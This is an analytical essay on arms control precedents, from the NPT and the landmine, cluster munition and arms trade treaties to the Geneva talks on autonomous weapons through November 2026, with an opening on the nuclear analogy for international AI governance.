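In September 2026 a candidate to lead the UN called for AI rules akin to those for nuclear weapons (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, Digital Journal, 2026), and proposals for an international AI agency often take the IAEA as a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is mostly software, and that no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Governments shared that alarm in 1946 and still failed to agree on controls. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, for instance by showing what to avoid. That is true, but negotiators need more than this to write a treaty. *An International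 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one attempt at a treaty text, borrows from earlier treaties but warns that precedent shows a mechanism is feasible and does not guarantee that it will work.

The closest parallel between nuclear and AI negotiations is the small number of leading states. If the United States and China presented matching drafts, other governments would have to take them seriously. American and Chinese officials do discuss AI, but they have published no common draft. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other states. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. They also blame the Baruch Plan's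 failure on the Soviet belief that it would preserve American dominance. China would have the same objection to a limit on AI that kept countries in their current ranking.

An AI version of the NPT bargain would let the leading countries keep their most capable systems while others accepted limits in exchange for access. Emery-Xu and colleagues have proposed a similar arrangement, which they call "NPT+". Countries would probably be harder to persuade than they were with the original treaty, because a country could have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but giving up frontier AI might slow its growth considerably.

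Verification is also harder for AI. IAEA inspectors account for physical material, which, unlike model weights, cannot be copied. Baker (2023), also in Hatz's review, argues that the difficulties could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have managed before if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, because few companies can make the advanced ones, but concede that chips give off no radiation to detect and that released model weights can spread in a way that has no nuclear equivalent. Inspectors could therefore plausibly monitor large data centres, but they would have much more trouble tracing a stolen model.

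Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that international organisations are often badly suited to direct participation by companies and often vehemently opposed to it. This may matter less for inspection, because the NPT requires the state to let inspectors into power stations, whoever owns them. It matters more during negotiation, when governments would depend on the companies to explain what a proposed limit would prevent.

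The IAEA's statute entered into force more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and the NPT about four and a half years after the first American draft. All the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi took place within a shorter span than either, so a treaty with fixed technical limits could be out of date before it took effect. The IAEA's drafters partly addressed this problem by writing general principles into the statute and leaving many details to the agency. AI negotiators could do the same, but governments would have to trust a board with decisions they had not yet seen. That was easier to accept in 1956, because a state that wanted no help from the agency could avoid its inspectors altogether.

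## Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade: treaties that left a blocked forum

The NPT could not work without both superpowers, but supporters of three later treaties on conventional weapons were willing to go ahead without some of the largest military powers after consensus rules blocked them in the forums where they began. Two of these efforts started in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus.

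### Landmines and the Ottawa process

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes near, and they can stay live for years after a war. The CCW's parties met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen their protocol on mines. Maslen and Herby (1998), who attended the later treaty talks for the International Committee of the Red Cross, recount in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the result fell far short of the ban more than 40 states already wanted. The protocol covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a government could avoid its rules by claiming that a mine had some other main purpose.

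Canada then offered to host the states that favoured a ban. Fifty took part in Ottawa in October 1996, and another 24 observed. In his closing speech the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet drafted. The invitation surprised the delegates, but in December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to negotiate a ban.

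Austria wrote the drafts. In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration supporting the Austrian text and Axworthy's deadline. At the final negotiation in Oslo that September, states that had backed the declaration could vote and the rest could only observe. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 participants and 32 observers.

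The Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, though Velin reports that the delegates never held one. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could judge where most delegations stood without seeking wording that everyone would accept. The rule still mattered because any change to the draft also needed two thirds, according to Arms Control Today, a magazine on weapons policy. African states, several of them heavily mined, made up about a third of the participants, so together they could block any concession they disliked.

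The United States announced only in August that it would take part. It wanted four things, or some combination of them:

- an exception for its mines in Korea
- permission to keep anti-tank systems that scatter anti-personnel mines alongside the anti-tank ones
- a right to withdraw if attacked
- a delay of nine years, which The Spokesman-Review calculated could have put off full compliance for as long as 19

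Australia, Germany and Spain were open to some of the changes the United States wanted, but most delegations were not. Delegates also told Velin that China and Russia would refuse any clear ban, so weakening the text for the Americans would still not persuade them to join. The United States withdrew before a vote it expected to lose, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September.

President Clinton defended the decision in his *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans, and that the mines there lay in marked areas with no civilians. He also complained that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems but not America's, and that the major producers had not been in Oslo. He was largely right about the producers, since China, Russia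 and India did not take part in the negotiation. He proposed instead to seek an export ban in the Conference on Disarmament, which never produced one.

### Cluster munitions, from Geneva to Dublin

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to go off and then act like landmines. Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 may have left a million unexploded bomblets. The CCW's review conference met in Geneva that November, with the subject fresh in delegates' minds.

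Thirty states supported negotiations on cluster munitions. Australia, China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States were among those that refused, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2006). The conference agreed only to another meeting of experts. On the last day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his government would hold its own conference. The head of the American delegation objected that leaving the CCW would weaken humanitarian law, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought*. A Norwegian official instead described the new process as parallel to the CCW.

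At Norway's request, forty-six governments committed themselves in Oslo in February 2007 to a treaty by the end of 2008. Britain was one of them, though it had opposed negotiations in Geneva three months earlier. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Treaty Effort Moving Ahead*, only Japan, Poland and Romania attended but declined to commit, because they still preferred the CCW.

The process grew quickly. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) records 67 states at the next conference, in Lima, and 138 in Vienna that December. Norway and six partners wrote the drafts. As in the landmine talks, the organisers asked states to support a declaration before the final negotiation, and 82 did so in Wellington in February 2008. Others could still sign up afterwards, and by May, 107 states had the right to take part in Dublin. Another 20 observed, according to the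 Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008). Under the rules, delegates had to seek general agreement but could vote. They adopted the treaty by acclamation on 30 May.

The United States did not attend the Dublin talks, but its allies raised one of its main concerns, that their soldiers could break the law by fighting alongside Americans who used cluster munitions. Article 21 therefore permits joint operations with states outside the treaty, so long as a member does not expressly ask for cluster munitions when it has sole control over the choice of weapon. Arms Control Today's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* (2008) credits the article's rather broad wording with making the treaty much easier for American allies to support. The treaty also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition aims at a single target and meets limits on weight and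 reliability. In the last days of the talks, Britain agreed to give up even the cluster bombs it had in service.

The CCW continued its own talks, but they also collapsed in November 2011, when about 50 states rejected an American-backed protocol that they considered weaker than the Dublin treaty. This time the consensus rule helped supporters of a ban.

### The arms trade vote

The Arms Trade Treaty was developed entirely within the UN, and it bans no weapon. It forbids governments to approve exports of conventional arms that would break a UN embargo, or that they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Before approving other exports, they must assess the risk of serious abuses. The General Assembly decided in 2009 to hold a negotiating conference, and required it to operate by consensus because the United States had made that a condition of its support.

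All 193 UN members could attend the conference in New York in July 2012. On the final day the United States asked for more time, Russia and others joined it, and the meeting ended without a treaty. The Assembly called a second conference for March 2013 under the same rule.

The Americans were ready to accept the new text, but on 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Syria complained, for example, that the treaty did not forbid arming rebel groups. The three also had an interest in blocking it, since Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes and Syria was fighting a civil war. Mexico suggested adopting the text anyway, arguing that nobody had defined consensus. Its foreign minister had overridden Bolivia in much the same way at Cancún. Russia protested, and the conference president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus.

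A group of states then took the text to the General Assembly. On 2 April, five days after the failure, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against, while China, India and Russia abstained.

### Removing the veto without leaving the UN

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked meeting | CCW review, 1995–96 | CCW review, November 2006 | UN conferences, July 2012 and March 2013 |
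| Next convenor | Canada, then Norway for the final talks | Norway, then Ireland for the final talks | UN General Assembly |
| New rule | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | General agreement, with voting allowed | Assembly vote |
| States at adoption | 90 participants | 107 participants | 180 voted or abstained |
| Signatures at opening | 121 or 122 | 94 | 67 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 | 50 |
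| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 | 24 December 2014 |

(Maslen and Herby give 121 signatures for the landmine treaty, while the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) gives 122.)

The General Assembly could adopt the arms trade text because it had created the conference, set its mandate and decision rule, and asked its president to report back afterwards. The Assembly's ordinary rules let it vote. Australia had already used the Assembly in this way for the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996. Every UN member belongs to the Assembly, so no government lost its seat when the text moved there. The UN Secretary-General became the treaty's depositary. The three objectors could no longer stop other states from having a treaty, but nobody could make them join it.

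Canada and Norway had less of this authority. They kept likely opponents from voting by asking for a declaration first. This made agreement much easier, but it gave those opponents a reasonable complaint that others had written the rules without them. The organisers still got some UN backing. The Assembly had called for a landmine ban before the Oslo talks, and it supported the cluster munitions treaty without a vote in December 2008. Advocates of moving the autonomous weapons talks out of the CCW have proposed both routes.

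A treaty put to a vote only at the end still contains concessions made while any state could threaten a veto. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates ammunition more lightly than weapons, partly because the United States opposed fuller coverage. Negotiators met many American demands, and the United States signed in September 2013, but the Senate never approved the treaty and President Trump renounced the signature six years later, in 2019. The landmine negotiators had refused American demands, and the United States stayed out of that treaty from the start. China abstained when the General Assembly voted on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined it in 2020.

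### Use, stockpiles and trade

The landmine treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the latest annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 94 countries have destroyed all their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Of the 162 parties, 157 report having no stockpiled mines left, and 32 have cleared all known mines from their land. Human Rights Watch (2024) also credits the treaty with reducing production and virtually ending international transfers.

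The treaty's effect on casualties is harder to judge. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. In 1997, Clinton put the toll at more than 25,000 a year. The whole difference cannot be attributed to the treaty, because the two figures come from different counts and the end of several wars presumably also reduced casualties. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party, accounted for about half of the 2025 total. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

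The Mine Ban Treaty has few means of enforcement. Its parties report on their own compliance each year and can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator. In 1997 Germany wanted something closer to real verification, but Mexico opposed it. Greece and Ukraine still hold landmine stockpiles in violation of the treaty.

Members of the cluster munitions treaty have a better record. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any of the treaty's 112 parties since they joined. But most recorded casualties now occur outside the treaty. Ukraine recorded 927 of the 1,063 casualties counted worldwide in 2025, according to DanChurchAid's *Cluster munitions continue to harm civilians as global progress faces new challenges* (2026), and neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In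 August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International (2026). North Korean cluster munitions have also turned up in Ukraine.

It is hard to tell what the Arms Trade Treaty has changed, because governments do not always publish their refusals of export licences. Britain and France, both parties to the treaty, kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen. Campaigners argued that the sales broke the treaty, and the two governments replied that they had assessed the risks as it required. A ban on mines leaves much less room for this kind of dispute.

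### The European withdrawals

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first withdrawal by any state from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that all five border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason.

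At least two of them plan to produce mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, which would revive a trade that had almost disappeared.

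The withdrawals were lawful because of a compromise made in 1997. Some negotiators had wanted no right to withdraw, since a government would be most tempted to use it in wartime, when the treaty mattered most. The final text required six months' notice, but a state at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends. So the countries that feared a Russian invasion could leave, but Ukraine, already at war, could not. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, some dropped by drones.

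Membership has fallen only from 166 to 162, because Lebanon joined in the meantime. This small drop understates the damage, because many members gave up mines they were never likely to need, while Finland and Poland could easily imagine needing theirs.

### Does stigma constrain states that never join?

Supporters of these treaties have always known that several major powers would stay out, so they rely on stigma. They argue that if most of the world treats a weapon as shameful, even states outside the treaty will hesitate to use it, sell it or be seen buying it. Human Rights Watch (2025) counts the stigma now attached to cluster munitions, together with the treaty itself, as the biggest accomplishment of the effort to ban them. The Red Cross made a similar case to the landmine negotiators in 1997, observing that most states had respected the 1899 ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets even though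 two major powers had voted against it.

The first decade after the landmine treaty gave this view some support. By 2008 trade in the mines had nearly ceased, and most of the large producers outside the treaty had generally stopped laying new ones. Clinton's conduct also fits this view. On the day he refused to sign, he ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that American forces could stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003, with replacements for Korea ready by 2006. He probably would not have set those dates that day without the pressure from Oslo, but the United States did not meet them.

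Opponents replied that stigma works only on weapons that armies can do without. Bent Wigotski, a Danish delegate in Dublin, told Arms Control Today that countries with more than 90% of the world's cluster munitions had no intention of joining. He thought the comparison with landmines was misleading because cluster munitions made up a much larger share of those countries' firepower. Stephen Mull of the State Department expected that a ban would be impossible for the same reason. Denmark joined the treaty despite Wigotski's doubts, but the largest holders did stay out.

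The war in Ukraine has mostly supported the sceptics' view. Russia has laid anti-personnel mines on a scale not seen for decades, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. The Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on landmines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reported that researchers had found visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The suspected system, GATOR, is the kind of mixed system that American negotiators tried to exempt in Oslo.

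Few governments use mines. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) puts the number of states outside the treaty at 35, and the latest monitoring report confirms new use by only four of them: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. But a country at peace has little reason to lay mines even without a stigma, so its restraint is weak evidence that the stigma works. Governments that expect to gain from the weapon are a better test, and their record is poor.

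Stigma seems to have had more effect on manufacturing and trade, where a company or government can give up a product without risking defeat in a war. Even that effect can wear off. According to The National (2026), Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped production. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States.

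## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions stopped negotiating in the CCW soon after it disappointed them, but governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have kept negotiating there since 2014, renewing the talks each time a mandate ran out.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human approval. It compares what its sensors detect with a profile of possible targets, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose operator makes every decision to fire is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

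### Renewals from 2013 to 2025

In 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and at the end of 2016 the parties' Fifth Review Conference created the GGE. Despite its name, the GGE is open to any CCW party, and its delegates speak for their governments.

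In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. The most important were that international humanitarian law (which protects civilians and limits how armies fight) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but neither required governments to change any weapons they were building.

Supporters of a treaty hoped the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would let the group negotiate one. The conference instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

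In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording left open whether the elements would go into a treaty or a non-binding document. It was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped it would finish before the end of 2025, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The group needed all 30 of its formal meeting days.

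Meanwhile, the parties' annual meetings were going badly. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the delegates met informally for all three days. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, noted that Russian delegates had tried to obstruct campaigners before. The parties had also planned three days for November 2025 but cut the meeting to one, and its Ugandan president accepted the job on that understanding. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. The delegates skipped the general debate and set dates for two GGE sessions and a Review Conference in 2026, which was all the talks needed to continue.

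### Resolutions in New York

From 2023, treaty supporters also used the UN General Assembly, where Russia could not block a text on its own. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December by 152 votes to 4, and a second in December 2024 by 166 to 3. The second resolution led to informal consultations in New York in 2025, where the dozens of UN members outside the CCW could take part. In den Bosch briefed them on the Geneva talks.

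Austria, Brazil, Cuba and 18 other states sponsored a third resolution. The First Committee passed it in 2025 with 156 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign for a treaty. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

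The fourth was more direct, calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The First Committee adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The article quoted a French researcher on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

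These large majorities were asking the CCW to act, and a vote for that commits a state to little. Fewer governments had committed themselves in Geneva. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text. A working paper that November, United Nations (2025), listed 44, including France, Germany and Pakistan. Finland was also on the list, although it was about to leave the landmine treaty. By September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

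### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after In den Bosch stopped the clock and called the delegates back for an evening session. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The elements first characterise autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator, and that can kill. An earlier draft in 2025 said only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reported that delegates argued for much of a session about adding "identify". The word was in the draft by December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) and stayed in. It arguably narrows the category, since a weapon must now be able to identify a target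 as well as select and attack it.

According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the text was final that he read this paragraph as defining the weapons by what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals to define them by their purpose or primary function, so a manufacturer could not avoid the definition by saying that it had designed a weapon for supervised use.

The characterisation excludes attacks in which people have already chosen the timing and the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that the attackers must have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If an officer sends a weapon against one column of tanks found by a scout, the attack is presumably excluded. If the weapon is sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley, it selects targets from a class, and the elements apply.

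#### Human judgement and control

Delegates had argued about human control for years. In 2025 Australia, Brazil, Germany and Britain supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia found the phrase too subjective, and the United States said humanitarian law contained no such requirement.

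In den Bosch summarised the outcome a week after the group adopted it, at the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement so that users comply with the law of armed conflict, and they list ways to exercise it. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on the talks, gives the main ones:

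- a responsible human chain of command directs the weapon's use
- users set suitable limits on the type of target, the scale and duration of the operation, and the area
- people can stop or disable the weapon where feasible
- states guard against biased data and models, and against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily

The elements also provide for legal reviews of weapons, and they state that responsibility for using one cannot pass to a machine.

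Türkiye accepted the report only after stating how it interpreted the text. It said the word "must" reflected obligations that each state already had, and that control did not mean constant direct supervision at every phase. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. A government that reads the report this way could endorse every paragraph without changing its policy.

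#### Prohibitions and restrictions

Many states had wanted two tiers of rules, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. The final elements confirm that existing prohibitions apply but add little to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, told the Review Conference that the group had failed to agree on the content of bans or restrictions and had settled for general principles. It said a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects had broad support but was not included in the final text.

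A softer provision survived, requiring that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. On 3 September, In den Bosch had weakened even this. In the transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the new wording ensured only that the matter "can be understood".

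On the same day he removed a paragraph that used the word "shall". Some delegations would not accept the word because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph might return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Austria said it had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Armenia had also wanted a provision on transferring the technology and on the risk that weapons would be diverted to other users.

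Switzerland called the draft of 3 September the minimum it could work with. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The consensus was an achievement after ten years of argument, but delegations reached it by dropping the list of things that nobody may build or use, which was the part treaty supporters cared about most.

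### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year, and in a video message he asked the parties to move towards negotiating one.

Russia stopped the conference before the debate began by blocking the agenda. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part. Much the same objection had made the 2024 meeting informal. The president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, began informal talks before noon but had no solution six hours later. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also reported the dispute.

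Two working papers submitted that month show that governments disagreed over whether an agreement should be binding. The United States, in a paper dated 4 November, argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and carry out without waiting for ratification. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, in a paper dated 13 November, asked for a new protocol on a fixed timetable and said negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements during the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had also called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Another draft mandate in the conference papers allowed two years.

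| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report for the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

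Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia opposed such rules. China's position was less clear. In September it had asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but had not said what the mandate should contain.

The conference agreed on a mandate early on Saturday 21 November. Thöni told reporters that the parties had chosen another word for "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relied on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the new word as "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate".

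The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration, and could not formally review how the convention was working. Nakamitsu regretted this at a time when civilian casualties were rising. But the procedural dispute did not prevent a decision on autonomous weapons, and Russia may not have wanted it to. Russia had said in September that the CCW was the best place for the subject and that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive. If the conference had ended without a mandate, treaty supporters would have had a much stronger reason to take the talks elsewhere.

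### What the new mandate permits

According to 日本時事新聞, the GGE is to write an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law for autonomous weapons and explain how to apply them. The group will consider how existing law applies, what would help governments carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

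The group's work falls somewhere between discussing rules and negotiating them. It may write a complete text, which could become a protocol with few changes if every party agrees. But it cannot conclude a treaty itself and does not have to recommend one, and a single government can block a recommendation.

The change of verb matters less than the change in what the group must produce. In 2021 the parties had already told it to "elaborate" "possible measures", and in 2023 they asked it for elements. They have now asked for the instrument itself, which makes this the strongest mandate the group has had. But the refusal to say "negotiate" shows that some governments still do not accept that a treaty is the aim, and they will have the same veto in 2028.

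People at the conference disagreed about how much it had achieved. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no new restrictions.

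The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and In den Bosch's successor will brief the parties that November. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The convention's small support unit will get one more full-time employee.

### Is existing law enough?

Everyone in the talks accepts that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Whatever the weapon, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for going beyond existing law, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States likewise argued that good use of autonomy can lower the risk to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need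 for new legal limits.

The ICRC replies that these rules depend on someone being able to foresee and limit what an attack will do. That is difficult if the person who activates a weapon does not know where or when it will strike. Austria adds that, without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The UN human rights office also worries about accountability, and about armed groups and criminals getting weapons that target people. (A treaty would not stop a criminal gang directly, but rules on manufacture and transfer could make the weapons harder to obtain, and the GGE's elements are weak on both.)

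Part of this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. If a commander cannot predict a weapon's effects at all, using it near civilians is probably already unlawful. A ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly make this explicit, but that would help a government's lawyers stop a purchase before a war began.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would create a new rule rather than clarify existing law, because soldiers are normally lawful targets. The ICRC (2026) wants any treaty to include this ban, along with a rule that limits other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. One could defend the ban on the grounds that soldiers, unlike tanks, can surrender, and a machine may not recognise when they do. Governments might still reject the ban, but the claim that existing law is sufficient does not answer this argument.

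The United States' proposed timetable also weakens its case for a non-binding document. Governments could carry out such a document without waiting for ratification, but the United States proposed to take until the end of 2029 to write a first version, two years after the seven treaty supporters wanted a finished draft of a protocol. The protocol might not have been in force any sooner, though, because ratification would have taken more time.

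### Three routes from here

#### A protocol to the CCW

The GGE would have to recommend a protocol in 2028 and the parties would have to agree to it, with a veto at each stage. In return, the states that own the most advanced weapons would help write the rules. Britain calls the convention "uniquely suited" to the task. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules would work only if countries with advanced technology took part, and that it wanted effective rules instead of binding ones. 日本時事新聞 finds this reasonable, because a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan but not its neighbours.

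That is a serious argument, but a state that takes part in the talks does not have to join any protocol that results. Governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used the weapons in war, and 111 of the 128 states that could join it have done so. The United States or Russia could spend years weakening a protocol on autonomous weapons and then not join it.

Negotiations can also start without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference on a new protocol, open to all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties among the states that were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, one more than needed. However, those governments had only said they were ready to negotiate, which is easier than forcing a conference on the United States and Russia, and two defections would lose the majority. The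 conference would also need a decision rule, and the opponents would be there to argue about it.

#### A General Assembly negotiation

The Assembly could convene a conference with a mandate to conclude a treaty and the power to decide by vote. Every UN member could take part, including those outside the CCW, and no state could block the result alone. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that supporters could win a majority, but probably a smaller one, since some of those governments want the subject to stay in Geneva. Russia would object to the move, and the United States would presumably vote against it, since it voted against even the request to negotiate in the CCW.

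Supporters would have to insist on voting from the start. If they accepted a consensus rule to keep the United States in the talks, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty, any one state could block a treaty in New York, just as it can in Geneva.

#### A process led by willing states

A government could instead host its own conference, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions. This is the quickest way to a strong text. The seven states behind the November proposal are obvious candidates to organise one, and enough governments might attend, judging by the campaign's count of 98. The participants could restore the paragraphs the GGE dropped and add the bans the ICRC wants.

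It is also the route that the leading military powers are least likely to join, and stigma would probably constrain them less than it did with landmines. A mine is easy to recognise after it explodes, but the forbidden feature of an autonomous weapon may be a software setting. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack. Campaigners would find it hard to shame a government that could plausibly say an officer had approved the strike.

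Some European supporters might also hesitate. Finland was willing to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons in a forum that includes Russia, but it has just left a landmine treaty that Russia never joined. It may not want to join another treaty without Russia, this time on a weapon that could matter more than landmines.

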